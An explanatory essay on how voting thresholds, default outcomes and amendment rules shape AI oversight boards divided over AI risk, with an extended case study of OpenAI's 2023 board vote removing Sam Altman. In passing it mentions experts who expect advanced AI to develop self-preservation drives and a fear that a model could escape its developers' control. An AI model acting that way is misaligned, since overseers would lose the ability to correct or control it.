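# Decision rules for AI oversight bodies whose members disagree about AI risk

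## Two ways a divided oversight body fails

An AI oversight body is a group of people with formal power over how a company, an industry or a country builds and uses artificial intelligence. Examples include an AI company's board of directors, a trust that elects some of those directors, an outside panel that reviews a company's products, a government commission, and a committee that writes technical standards. These bodies may have to decide whether to release a model, pause the training of a new one, remove a chief executive, change their own rules, or admit a new member. Some panels can only advise. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggested in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that a stronger panel could veto a release, or at least delay it.

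Members of any board disagree, but disagreements about AI can be enormous. Two members of the same body may differ a thousandfold in their estimates of the chance that the product under review will lead to a catastrophe, and a third may think the question is silly. A body this divided can fail in two ways. It may be unable to decide anything, or one group of members may gain a brief majority and use it to do something irreversible. The obvious remedies conflict, because a rule that makes it harder for a brief majority to act also makes it harder for the body to decide anything.

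### What the members disagree about

Schuett and colleagues define risk in the standard way, as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Let p be the chance that releasing a model leads to catastrophe, L the loss if it does, and B the benefit of releasing, with L and B in the same unit. A simple voting rule follows from the definition: a member votes to hold the model back when p × L is greater than B, or equivalently when p is greater than B/L.

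Suppose everyone agrees that the loss would be 200 times the benefit. The break-even point is then 1/200, or 0.5%. A member who puts p at 10% gets an expected loss of 20B and votes to hold. Her colleague puts p at 0.01%, gets an expected loss of 0.02B, and votes to release. Both use the same rule, with the same L and B. They are also both far from changing their votes, since she would have to cut her estimate twentyfold and he would have to raise his fiftyfold.

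Public estimates of "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, vary more than that. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures from 0% (Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta) through about 50% (the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky).

Members can disagree about L and B as well as about probabilities, because L and B depend on values: how much worse the death of everyone is than the death of a million people, whether people not yet born count, and how much an earlier cure for a disease is worth. The same paper notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned risks of roughly 10–25% and continue to build AI. They may accept a high p but think that the benefit is vast, or that holding back would add little safety because a rival would build it anyway.

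Survey evidence also supports the opposite combination. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of American national security professionals. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. Of the respondents, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths by 2050. But 61% put the probability of catastrophe at or above their limit for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% thought the chance was below 5% but still at or above their limit.

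The remaining source is the burden of proof. Two members may agree on L and B, and agree that nobody can narrow p down further than between 0.01% and 10%. If one thinks the company must show that the model is safe enough before release, and the other thinks that whoever wants to stop a product must show that it is dangerous, they will vote against each other every time, even though they agree on the facts. Neil Thompson of MIT FutureTech, a research group, appealed to the stricter standard in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), saying that risks of 10% would be treated as intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. A member who thinks of AI as software will answer that software companies do not normally have to prove their products harmless before selling them.

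Knowing which of these it is arguing about helps a body, because the remedies differ. More testing can narrow the range for p, but it can't show how to weigh L. A body can settle the burden of proof by rule before it considers any particular model.

### Why a middle figure does not settle it

The natural suggestion is to meet halfway. In the example, that goes wrong almost at once:

| Figure for p | p × L, with L = 200B | Verdict |
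|---|---|---|
| 10% (first member) | 20B | hold |
| 5.005% (arithmetic mean) | 10.01B | hold |
| 0.32% (geometric mean) | 0.63B | release |
| 0.01% (second member) | 0.02B | release |

The arithmetic mean adds the two figures and halves the result. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root, which is arguably the more natural midpoint for numbers that differ by a factor of a thousand. The arithmetic mean favors holding and the geometric mean favors release, so the members would disagree about which average to use. They would also have a reason to misstate their figures if they knew the figures would be averaged. Under the arithmetic mean, the worried member has nearly all the influence. Raising her figure from 10% to 20% doubles the result, while her colleague could drop to zero and barely change it.

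Splitting the difference between members' estimates of p still produces a yes or a no, so one member gets nothing, whereas in a wage dispute half a pay rise is worth something to both sides. A member who believes p is 10% also has no reason to act as if it were 0.32%. A well-informed colleague's estimate would be a better reason for her to move, because it is evidence about p. Researchers have run experiments on how far discussion shifts people who start this far apart.

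Bargaining over the action instead of the number sometimes works. If a month of extra testing would catch much of the danger and sacrifice little of B, both members might accept it. But a compromise that looks like a midpoint may not be one. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported a debate about keeping the most advanced future models for internal use only. That would largely address the concern of a member who fears what outsiders might do with a model. For a member who fears that the model will escape its developers' control, it would leave most of p in place and sacrifice part of B. An Anthropic spokesperson made much the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

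### How far insiders and experts disagree

Mills's November 2026 article is also the clearest sign that people inside the AI companies are split too. She drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some of the worried insiders think the problem of controlling the models is fixable, while others say the companies should stop training new ones entirely. The article gives no count of either camp, so it is good evidence of the division but not of its size. Two months earlier, a senior Anthropic researcher had put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, after a colleague resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

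People also disagree about how soon any of this matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record) in 2047. The definition was demanding, requiring a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both dates assume that it arrives this century, which the median expert considered 80% likely. By comparison, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults.

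These are different milestones, and neither is a forecast of harm. Still, a director who expects the dangerous systems around 2050 will read the same release proposal very differently from one who expects them before 2030. The panel's dates may be too late, since its survey closed in May 2026. One benchmark measures the length of software task that a model can complete reliably. The panel's median guesses for the end of the year were between three and four hours, but a model had passed the three-hour mark before the survey closed.

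Survey results on the danger of AI depend heavily on the question. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech surveyed 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years if nobody acts. The survey counted financial losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, so the near-unanimity it suggests covers harms far short of extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, and only 3% prioritised existential risk. A researcher could easily belong to both majorities, because people can think a catastrophe possible and still worry more about something else. Others object to asking for such probabilities at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey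 Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised a survey for asking researchers the probability of human extinction, and reported critics who say that such talk draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. A member of an oversight body who shares this view would have no value of p to enter in the formula.

These opinions are correlated, which is the most useful finding for voting rules. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters. People in one see AI as a controllable tool, think catastrophic risks are overstated and expect to be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. People in the other see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation. Because these opinions go together, the same board members will tend to vote together on release,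 training and the choice of chief executive, instead of forming different alliances for each vote.

Field's survey had a 10% response rate and included only about ten safety researchers, so the exact proportions deserve little trust. The clusters also overlap. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. A real board is likely to have some people between the clusters.

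### Deadlock and the capture-like move

Suppose a nine-member body must vote on whether to release one finished model. Four members fear catastrophe and put p near 10%. Three see AI as ordinary technology and put p near 0.01%. The other two put it close to 0.5%, which is the break-even point if L is 200 times B. The four and the three are each a faction, meaning that they vote together because they share a view of AI risk, whether or not they coordinate. A decision needs five votes, so neither faction can decide alone, and the result depends on the two swing members in between.

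A body is deadlocked when no option can get the votes it needs on a matter the body has to settle. If both swing members abstain, a motion to release the model gets three votes and a motion to hold it gets four, so the body is deadlocked. If five members would release the model after another month of tests, the body is not deadlocked, because it can pass that proposal instead. Failing to agree on a joint statement about the nature of intelligence is not deadlock either, because the body does not have to settle that question.

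In a capture-like move, a faction uses a temporary majority to make a fast, hard-to-reverse change in who controls the body or what it permits. Suppose an alarming test result arrives the night before the meeting, and one swing member sides with the faction's four members. Their five votes can hold the release, which is the purpose of the vote. But the same five could remove the chief executive that afternoon, create four new seats and fill them with people who share the faction's view. The faction would then have eight of the thirteen seats, and would keep its majority even if the swing member changed his mind a week later.

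The three can do it too. After an impressive demonstration, they might win over both swing members and publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), after which nobody can recall the copies.

A capture-like move comes from inside the body, and the voting rule makes it possible. This differs from regulatory capture, in which an industry gradually comes to steer the agency that regulates it through lobbying, job offers or the agency's reliance on the industry's knowledge. One respondent to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey described policymakers in the conditions that allow regulatory capture, dependent on "industry voices" and with "no independent capacity for evaluation". Changing the number of votes needed does little about regulatory capture, because it comes from outside, takes years and may never involve a contested vote.

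A change of majority is not always a capture-like move. A body that used to hold models back may start releasing them because terms ended and new members arrived by the usual route. The losers may hate this, but they can reverse the policy later in the same way. A rough test is whether the other side could undo the change with the same number of votes if it won over the swing members next month. Acting quickly is not enough to make a move capture-like, since a body that learns of a serious flaw on Monday should be able to stop a release on Tuesday. Reversibility is a matter of degree. A company can release a model it has held back, but by then customers and staff may have left for a competitor.

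### Default outcomes

The default outcome is what happens if the body decides nothing. In the earlier deadlock, three of the nine members voted for release, four voted to hold the model and two abstained. The same opinions and votes lead to release, as the three wanted, if the charter lets the company release a model unless the body objects, but the model is held, as the four wanted, if the charter requires the body's approval.

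That is why "no decision" is never neutral. Without a decision, the model is either released or withheld by default, and one faction prefers that outcome. That faction has little reason to compromise, because it only has to keep the other side below five votes, without persuading anyone of its own position. It can do this by asking for another report or encouraging the swing members to wait. Whoever wants to depart from the default has to collect the votes, so the person who writes the default into the charter also assigns the burden of proof, possibly without noticing.

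Many defaults are not written in the charter. While members argue, a training run carries on, a chief executive stays in office and an empty seat stays empty, which may decide a vote. Defaults on different matters can also favor opposite sides. The four may be content with a deadlock that keeps this model off the market, then find that it also lets the company go on training a more powerful one.

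The formula gives some support to holding releases by default. A short delay forfeits part of B, while a mistaken release could cause the loss L, and the company can still release later. The argument weakens as the delay gets longer. It is weaker still if the model would help repair security flaws that attackers are already using, because then waiting is also risky. An indefinite hold also gives the company a strong reason to work around the body or abolish it.

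## How the size of the required majority changes what a divided body can do

The nine-member body in the earlier example has a cautious faction of four, a sceptical faction of three and two swing members. Its charter requires five votes. If it required six, seven or nine, the same members could do quite different things.

Raising the threshold shrinks the blocking minority, the smallest group whose refusal stops a decision. In a body of n members where a decision needs q votes, that group has n − q + 1 members. For example, if a nine-member body requires five votes, four refusals still leave five votes in favor, so stopping a decision takes five refusals.

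| Votes needed | Blocking minority | The cautious four can act with | The sceptical three can act with | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | one swing member | both swing members | neither faction |
| 6 | 4 | both swing members | both swing members and one cautious member | the cautious faction |
| 7 | 3 | both swing members and one sceptic | both swing members and two cautious members | both factions |
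| 9 | 1 | everyone | everyone | any single member |

When five votes are required, the swing members decide the outcome if the two factions disagree. When six are required, the four cautious members can block any proposal on their own, while the three sceptics need a swing member to join them. The cautious faction has this advantage only because it has one more member, whether or not anyone intended it.

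When seven votes are required, every decision needs at least one vote from each faction. The two swing members lose most of their influence, because the factions can pass a deal without them and their votes are not enough to let either faction act without the other. If nobody in either faction ever crosses over, the default outcome prevails on every issue that divides them. When nine votes are required, one member with an unusual view can block a decision as effectively as a faction of four.

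### Replacing a member or leaving a seat empty

A faction can decide everything alone once it has as many seats as the threshold requires votes, so raising the threshold by one vote means the faction must gain one more seat. A veto can pass from one faction to another more easily than full control can.

| Votes needed | Seats the cautious faction must gain to decide alone | Seats the sceptical faction must gain to decide alone | Smallest change that alters which faction can block |
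|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | a cautious member replaces a swing member |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | the cautious faction loses one seat, or the sceptics gain one |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | the sceptics lose one seat |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | the sceptics lose all three seats |

Suppose a sceptic replaces a cautious member, leaving three cautious members, two swing members and four sceptics. If five votes are required, the sceptics now need only one swing member, as the cautious faction did before. At six votes, the veto passes from the cautious faction to the sceptics, and at seven, both factions keep their vetoes. If a sceptic then replaces another cautious member, the sceptics have five seats and the cautious faction has two. The sceptics can then decide everything alone at five votes and need one more vote at six. At seven they need both swing members, but the cautious faction can no longer block a decision on its own.

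The effect of an empty seat depends on how the charter states the threshold. Suppose both swing members resign, leaving four cautious members and three sceptics. If the charter requires five votes, neither faction can pass anything the other opposes. If it requires a majority of the members in office, four votes are enough, and the cautious faction gains control without gaining a vote. If only one seat is empty and the charter requires six votes, three members can block a decision instead of four, which gives the sceptics a veto. A two-thirds threshold would have the same effect, because two-thirds of eight rounds up to six. If the charter requires nine votes, no decision can pass while a seat is empty.

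The same question arises with abstentions. Both swing members abstained in the earlier deadlocked vote, and the cautious four would have won it if only votes cast had counted under the charter.

### The gridlock interval

Many decisions have more than two options. Suppose the body is deciding how many months a model must be tested before release, and the members' preferred figures, from least to most cautious, are 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 12 and 18. Suppose also that each member likes an option less the further it is from her own figure.

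Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, shows that in this setting, if the members are numbered from 1 to n along the scale and the threshold is q, no proposal can defeat a policy that lies between the preferred points of member n − q + 1 and member q. Political scientists call this range the gridlock interval. At a threshold of five, both ends of the interval are member 5's preferred point, so the body ends up at the five months that this middle member wants, which is Duncan Black's median voter theorem. The interval runs from 4 to 8 months at a threshold of six, from 2 to 10 at seven, and from 0 to 18 at nine.

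Suppose a nine-member body needs seven votes to change its rule, and the existing rule requires three months of testing. Six members want more testing, but they are one vote short, so the rule stays at three months. If the existing rule required nine months, six members would want less testing, and the rule would stay at nine months. The same nine people would keep a rule three times as strict only because they started with it.

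A higher threshold can also protect a policy from a change in membership. If someone who wants 12 months replaces the swing member who wants 5, the middle figure jumps to 8, because no member wants a figure between 5 and 8. At a threshold of five, the policy moves to 8 months too. At a threshold of seven, the interval becomes 2 to 12 months and the five-month rule stays in place. If someone who wants 1 month instead replaces the cautious member who wants 8, the middle figure moves only from 5 to 4, because both swing members remain. Miller describes an extreme case in which 435 legislators form two clusters of 218 and 217, much like the US House of Representatives. Moving one legislator from the larger cluster to the smaller shifts the center around which majority decisions gather from one cluster to the other.

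### Why simple majority is the usual starting point

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, only simple majority rule meets four conditions. The rule must always give a result, even if the result is a tie. It must treat all voters alike (anonymity) and both options alike (neutrality). And if the votes are tied and one voter switches to an option, that option must win. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* applies this to higher thresholds, which still treat voters alike but are not neutral, because they make one option harder to adopt than the other. In *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (2008), Dasgupta and Maskin similarly found that, for choices among several options, majority rule satisfies five standard conditions across a wider range of preferences than essentially any other rule.

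Neutrality is the condition worth debating for an AI oversight body, because a member who thinks a mistaken release could be catastrophic and a mistaken hold only expensive has no reason to want a rule that treats release and hold alike.

The political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor defended simple majority without requiring neutrality. They considered a member who does not know which side she will be on in future votes and wants to be on the winning side as often as possible. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson 2000) gives a short proof that simple majority serves such members best on average. In any vote, more people are satisfied when the larger side wins, so a rule that always picks the larger side produces the most satisfaction in total.

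The proof assumes that every win is worth the same. Suppose instead that an unwanted release hurts each opponent w times as much as an unwanted hold hurts each supporter of release. The total is then highest if the body releases only when supporters outnumber opponents by more than w to one, which puts the threshold at w/(1 + w) of the votes. If w is 2, the threshold is two-thirds. If w is above 8, a nine-member body should release only when it is unanimous. If w is below 1, the threshold falls below one half. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* (Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues, 2017) describes such sub-majority rules, which let a minority act when its benefit exceeds the majority's loss. However, members who disagree about AI risk will disagree about w for the same reasons.

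### The two costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue that the best threshold minimizes the total of two burdens on each member. One is the harm from being outvoted, which shrinks as the threshold rises and disappears at unanimity. The other is the time and effort the group spends reaching agreement, which grows as the threshold rises.

In the nine-member body, a decision can go against up to four members at a threshold of five, three at six, two at seven and none at nine. Higher thresholds also make motions harder to pass. Nine people can vote yes or no in 512 ways, and a motion passes in 256 of them at a threshold of five, 130 at six, 46 at seven and one at nine. Real members don't vote at random, but the counts give a rough idea of how quickly agreement gets rarer as the threshold rises. Agreement also gets rarer in larger bodies. If two-thirds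 must agree and each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, 25% of motions pass in a body of nine and 12% in a body of eighteen. Dixon and Holden (2009) argue in *Amending the Constitution* that the two-thirds requirement for amending the US Constitution has become harder to meet as the voting bodies have grown.

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough research note, reports a prediction by the lawyers Eric Posner and Alan Sykes that groups whose members want similar things will choose lower thresholds. That makes sense, since such members lose little when the others outvote them. Members of a body divided over AI have a lot to lose from each other's decisions, which is a reason for a high threshold, but they also find it hard to agree, which is a reason for a low one. Buchanan and Tullock's scheme describes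 this trade-off but doesn't specify what the threshold should be. Many organisations have responded by using several thresholds. The International Monetary Fund, for example, needs 85% of its weighted votes to amend its articles or change members' quotas, and 70% for investment decisions.

### Voting cycles

With three or more options, simple majority can fail in another way. Suppose the body must choose between releasing a model, keeping it for the company's internal use, and shelving it. The members rank the options like this:

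| Members | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cautious | shelve | release | internal use |
| Two swing | internal use | shelve | release |
| Three sceptical | release | internal use | shelve |

The cautious members here think that secret use inside the company is worse than release, because outsiders could not watch for problems. Release beats internal use by seven votes to two, internal use beats shelving by five to four, and shelving beats release by six to three. Five members can therefore replace whatever the body has chosen, and whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner.

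A higher threshold breaks the cycle. If six votes are required, the five votes for internal use over shelving are no longer enough, so no option can defeat shelving. If seven are required, no option can defeat either shelving or release, so the body keeps whichever of the two it already has.

*Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* (Greenberg, 1979) gives the threshold that guarantees an unbeaten option whatever the members want. With T options, the threshold must exceed (T − 1)/T of the members, so nine members choosing among three options need seven votes. Six votes are enough for the rankings above, but if the members split into three groups of three, their rankings can form a cycle in which every option loses to another by six votes to three. Five options require eight votes, and nine or more require unanimity. If the options vary continuously along m separate scales,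 such as length of testing and breadth of access, the threshold must exceed m/(m + 1) of the members.

Those are worst cases. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found conditions under which no proposal can defeat the policy that the average voter wants at a threshold of 64%, however many scales there are. Roughly, there must be many voters, and their opinions must have a single peak and thin out towards the extremes. Six votes out of nine would exceed 64%, but nine people in two opposed factions do not meet these conditions, so the result does not guarantee that six votes would be enough for a divided board. Factions may matter less than this suggests, however. When Miller divided his 435 legislators into two clusters, there was still an unbeaten policy at a threshold of only 230 votes, or 53%.

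A body can also avoid cycles without raising its threshold by voting on one scale at a time. When members differ only over how many months to test, Black's theorem applies and five votes are enough.

### Votes as evidence

The arguments so far treat votes as expressions of what members want, but in 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet treated them as evidence about which answer is right. His jury theorem assumes that a question has a right answer, that each member is more likely than not to find it, and that members err independently. A majority is then more reliable than any one member, and becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each of nine members has a 60% chance of judging correctly whether a model is safe, a simple majority is right 73% of the time.

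Under the same assumptions, a higher threshold leads the body to release fewer dangerous models but hold back more safe ones. If release requires five votes, the body would release 27% of dangerous models and hold back 27% of safe ones. If it requires seven, the body would release 2.5% of dangerous models and hold back 77% of safe ones.

A divided body breaks the assumptions. If the members of each faction always err together, the nine votes contain only three independent opinions, and a simple majority is right about 65% of the time. A more serious problem is that members who agree on the facts may still apply different standards of proof. If one member accepts up to a 2% chance of catastrophe and another only up to 0.5%, they will split over a model whose risk both estimate at 1%, and neither has made a mistake that a larger group could average out. The tally of such votes is little evidence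 of whether the model is dangerous. Asking members for their probabilities separately from their votes would at least show which kind of disagreement the body has.

Requiring a unanimous vote for release can make a wrongful release more likely. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed a similar effect for juries in 1998. They found that unanimous juries can convict the innocent more often than juries that decide by majority, if jurors consider when their own votes would matter. Suppose nine members must all agree to release a model that was as likely to be safe as not before testing, and each has privately seen the result of one test that is 60% reliable. A member whose test went badly may reason that her vote matters only if the other eight vote for release. If they do so because their tests went well, the odds are about 17 to 1 that the model is safe, so she votes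 for release too. But her colleagues may be reasoning in the same way, in which case their votes are weaker evidence that their tests went well than she supposes.

This objection to unanimity is weak for most oversight boards. It assumes that members share the same goal, hold private evidence and do not tell each other what they saw. Odds of 17 to 1 that the model is safe also leave about a 6% chance that it is dangerous, so a member who accepts at most a 0.5% chance would still refuse.

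### Voting to protect the next default

A different kind of strategic voting is more worrying for a body that meets repeatedly. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) studies decisions that stay in force until the next one replaces them. Suppose a new security flaw convinces even the sceptics that the company should suspend a product for a month. If they vote for the suspension, it becomes the default, and ending it will require votes from cautious members who may prefer to keep it. So the sceptics vote against a suspension they think is right. Likewise, the cautious members may refuse to lift a suspension they agree is no longer necessary, because reinstating it would require the sceptics' votes.

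In the basic model, two players repeatedly choose between the same two policies, and the current policy remains the default unless both agree to change it. Circumstances vary at random, moving both players' preferences in the same direction. In one numerical example, the players' real preferences differ 34% of the time but they vote differently 77% of the time, although on average both prefer the same policy. When a player expects more disagreement, she expects the default to last longer, so she defends her preferred default harder, which causes more disagreement. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) add that even players with very similar preferences can reach complete gridlock if they care enough about the future.

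The size of the required majority matters because the distortion arises when the body needs one member's consent to move in one direction and a different member's consent to move back. In the nine-member body, a threshold of five makes the same middle member decisive in both directions. She can undo her own decision next month, so she has no reason to vote against her current view. At a threshold of seven, moving towards caution requires member 3's consent and moving back requires member 7's, and each has a default to defend. A higher threshold therefore makes agreement harder both by requiring more votes and by giving members a reason to withhold them.

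Dziuda and Loeper propose stopping today's decision from becoming tomorrow's default. A sunset clause does this by ending a measure on a fixed date unless the body renews it. If every suspension lapses after 30 days, a sceptic can vote for one without fearing that it will last for years. These results come from models of far-sighted voters choosing between two policies, so the percentages are illustrations and not forecasts for any real board, although the motive the models describe is easy to recognise.

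### Whether a supermajority is the cautious choice

*The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) says that supermajority rules, which set the threshold above one half, "protect the status quo from accidental majorities". People often recommend these rules as the careful option when the stakes are high, but whether they are careful depends on what the status quo is.

Suppose six members want to hold a model and three want to release it. The table shows the result under two charters:

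| Votes needed for a decision | Company may release unless the body objects | Company needs the body's approval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | held | held |
| 6 | held | held |
| 7 | released | held |
| 9 | released | held |

If the company may release by default, raising the threshold from six votes to seven allows the release of a model that two-thirds of the body wanted to stop. Under this charter, the sceptics should therefore welcome the higher threshold and the cautious members should oppose it. A supermajority rule also makes it harder to interrupt a training run or withdraw a harmful product, because both continue by default even if no charter says so.

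Under either charter, a supermajority requirement does protect against one faction filling the body with its allies. At a threshold of five, the four cautious members needed only one alarmed swing member to do this. At seven, they would also need either a second swing member and a sceptic or two sceptics. It is therefore reasonable to support a high threshold for changing who controls the body while opposing one for pausing a model.

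### Separate thresholds for stopping and starting

A charter can set one threshold for stopping an activity and another for starting it. For example, suspending a product might take four votes and releasing a new one six. Such a charter deliberately gives up May's neutrality, and the formula w/(1 + w) supports this when one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

If four members of a nine-member body can suspend a product and the other five can restore it, the body may reverse itself at every meeting. To prevent this, the votes required to suspend and to restore must add up to more than the number of members, so if four votes can suspend a product, restoring it must take at least six. A cautious faction of four can then suspend any product and keep it suspended until one of them changes sides. A charter can favor one outcome even more strongly by using reverse consensus, under which a decision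 takes effect unless everyone agrees to reject it.

Dziuda and Loeper show that making a hold harder to lift can make holds rarer. In their three-member example, the middle member leans towards one policy, treated here as release. Under simple majority, release is in force 69% of the time. If two votes could impose a hold but lifting it took all three, and members voted by their current views, release would be in force only 55% of the time. But the middle member foresees that she might be unable to lift a hold, so she almost never agrees to one, and release is in force 99.96% of the time. The later *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018) finds more generally that strategic voting works against whatever bias the rule contains. A stopping power that expires would weaken this effect. If four members could suspend a product once, for 30 days, and extending the suspension took five, the four would have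 time to investigate but could not impose a permanent ban.

The case for unequal thresholds is strongest when the company could never undo one of the options, such as publishing a model's weights. Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, modelled a large, polarised electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to leave a union, where leaving is final and remaining is not. They found that setting the threshold for leaving too low can do far more harm than setting it too high. Under simple majority, voters may leave quickly even when nearly everyone would be better off never leaving, because those who expect the others to vote to leave soon anyway see little reason to keep voting to remain. A member of an AI oversight body who expects the weights to be published eventually could vote to publish them now for the same reason.

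Moldovanu and Rosar also studied a rule under which either outcome becomes final only if it wins by a set margin, and otherwise the members vote again later. In the nine-member body, seven members could vote to publish the weights or to rule out publication for good, and any closer result would keep the weights private until the next vote. The comparison with Brexit is limited because waiting is reversible in the model. If rivals overtake the company while the body waits, the members who wanted to publish may lose something they can't get back.

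### Rules that survive a vote on themselves

These thresholds have little force if a smaller majority can change them. In California, school bonds needed two-thirds of the vote until 2000, but a ballot initiative could change that requirement with a simple majority. Barbera and Jackson recount that an initiative passed that year with 53.4% of the vote and lowered the requirement to 55%.

Barbera and Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if members voting under it would not replace it. They describe a body of ten in which four members almost never favor change and six almost always do. A simple majority of six votes is not self-stable in this body. The six would prefer a threshold of four, which would let them make changes even when some of them disagreed, and they have exactly enough votes to adopt it. Thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable. In another example, with five members of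 three types, no threshold is self-stable.

A separate rule for amending the voting rule solves this. In their model, using a simple majority for ordinary business is always self-stable if amendments require unanimity. It is often self-stable if amendments require two-thirds, but this can fail when opinion is lopsided. For example, in a body of sixteen where eleven members nearly always favor change, those eleven want a threshold below a majority and have the two-thirds needed to adopt it.

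A rule can be self-stable, and so last a long time, even if it is a bad rule. Still, a seven-vote requirement for publishing weights gives no protection if five members can amend the charter, because those five can lower the requirement and then publish. Requiring seven votes for amendments as well prevents this, but it also lets three members stop the body from correcting a threshold that turns out to be wrong.

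## OpenAI's board: from a bare majority in 2023 to two-thirds in 2025

OpenAI has changed the vote it needs for its most contentious decision, dismissing the chief executive. In November 2023, four of its six directors removed Sam Altman without warning, and he returned five days later. Since October 2025, dismissing him has required two-thirds of the directors who are not employees. The new rule would still have let the same people remove him in 2023.

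### Nine directors become six

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Investors had no say in its governance (Fortune, 2023), so only the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive or one another. Using tax filings and archived web pages, Loeber counts nine directors at the start of that year. Reid Hoffman left in January, Shivon Zilis in March and Will Hurd in July, and nobody replaced them. The six who remained were Altman, the chairman Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

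The 2016 bylaws let a majority of directors act without prior notice. Dismissing Altman would have taken five votes in January, when the board had nine members, but only four by July, when it had six. Loeber thinks the removal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. On votes alone, two would have had to stay, since four is a majority of seven but not of eight.

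Loeber wondered whether the board had deadlocked over new directors. A commenter on his history, citing press reports, says it had. If so, the deadlock gave a smaller group the chance to make a sudden change.

Sutskever had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman. In an October 2025 deposition for OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company, he said he had considered Altman's removal for "at least a year". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* also reports that his concerns went back about a year. When the number of votes needed depends on how many directors are in office, a director who lacks the votes can wait for others to resign.

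### The removal and the return

By his own account, Sutskever discussed Altman with the three outside directors, who asked him for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to those three, in a disappearing email, and wrote a similar memo about Brockman. He said he had not sent the first memo to Altman because, if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

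On 17 November 2023 the board met without Brockman and removed Altman as chief executive and director. Minutes later, in another surprise meeting, it removed Brockman from the board. He could have kept his job at the company but resigned the same day. OpenAI said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors.

The decision began to lose support over the weekend. Fortune reports that Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, pushed to rehire Altman and Brockman, and that the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. More than 700 of roughly 750 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated them. By Monday, Sutskever had changed sides too. Altman returned that week, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

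On the original board, Sutskever's change of mind would have been enough to block the dismissal. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have opposed the three outsiders, and the motion would have failed by three votes to three. But Altman and Brockman had lost their board seats, so the outsiders held three of the four remaining votes. The losing side won over the swing member within three days but still could not reverse the decision by voting. Removing Altman and Brockman from the board therefore fits the definition of a capture-like move, whatever the motives behind it.

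The employees reversed the board's decision instead. Most oversight bodies have no equivalent check, because it depends on staff who can credibly threaten to leave together and whose departure would ruin the organisation. It also protects only people the staff like. Sutskever recalled executives telling the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. If she was right, the staff's threat gave the board no reason to back down, but the board could not run a company without employees.

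### Was it about AI risk or about candour?

Some of the evidence points to AI risk as a reason for the board's 2023 vote. Fortune relayed a New York Times report that Sutskever feared Altman was bringing the technology to market too quickly, without considering the dangers. McCauley testified that she doubted the nonprofit was exercising meaningful oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", according to Piedmont Exedra. Loeber points out that McCauley and Toner both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and argues that this made their votes predictable.

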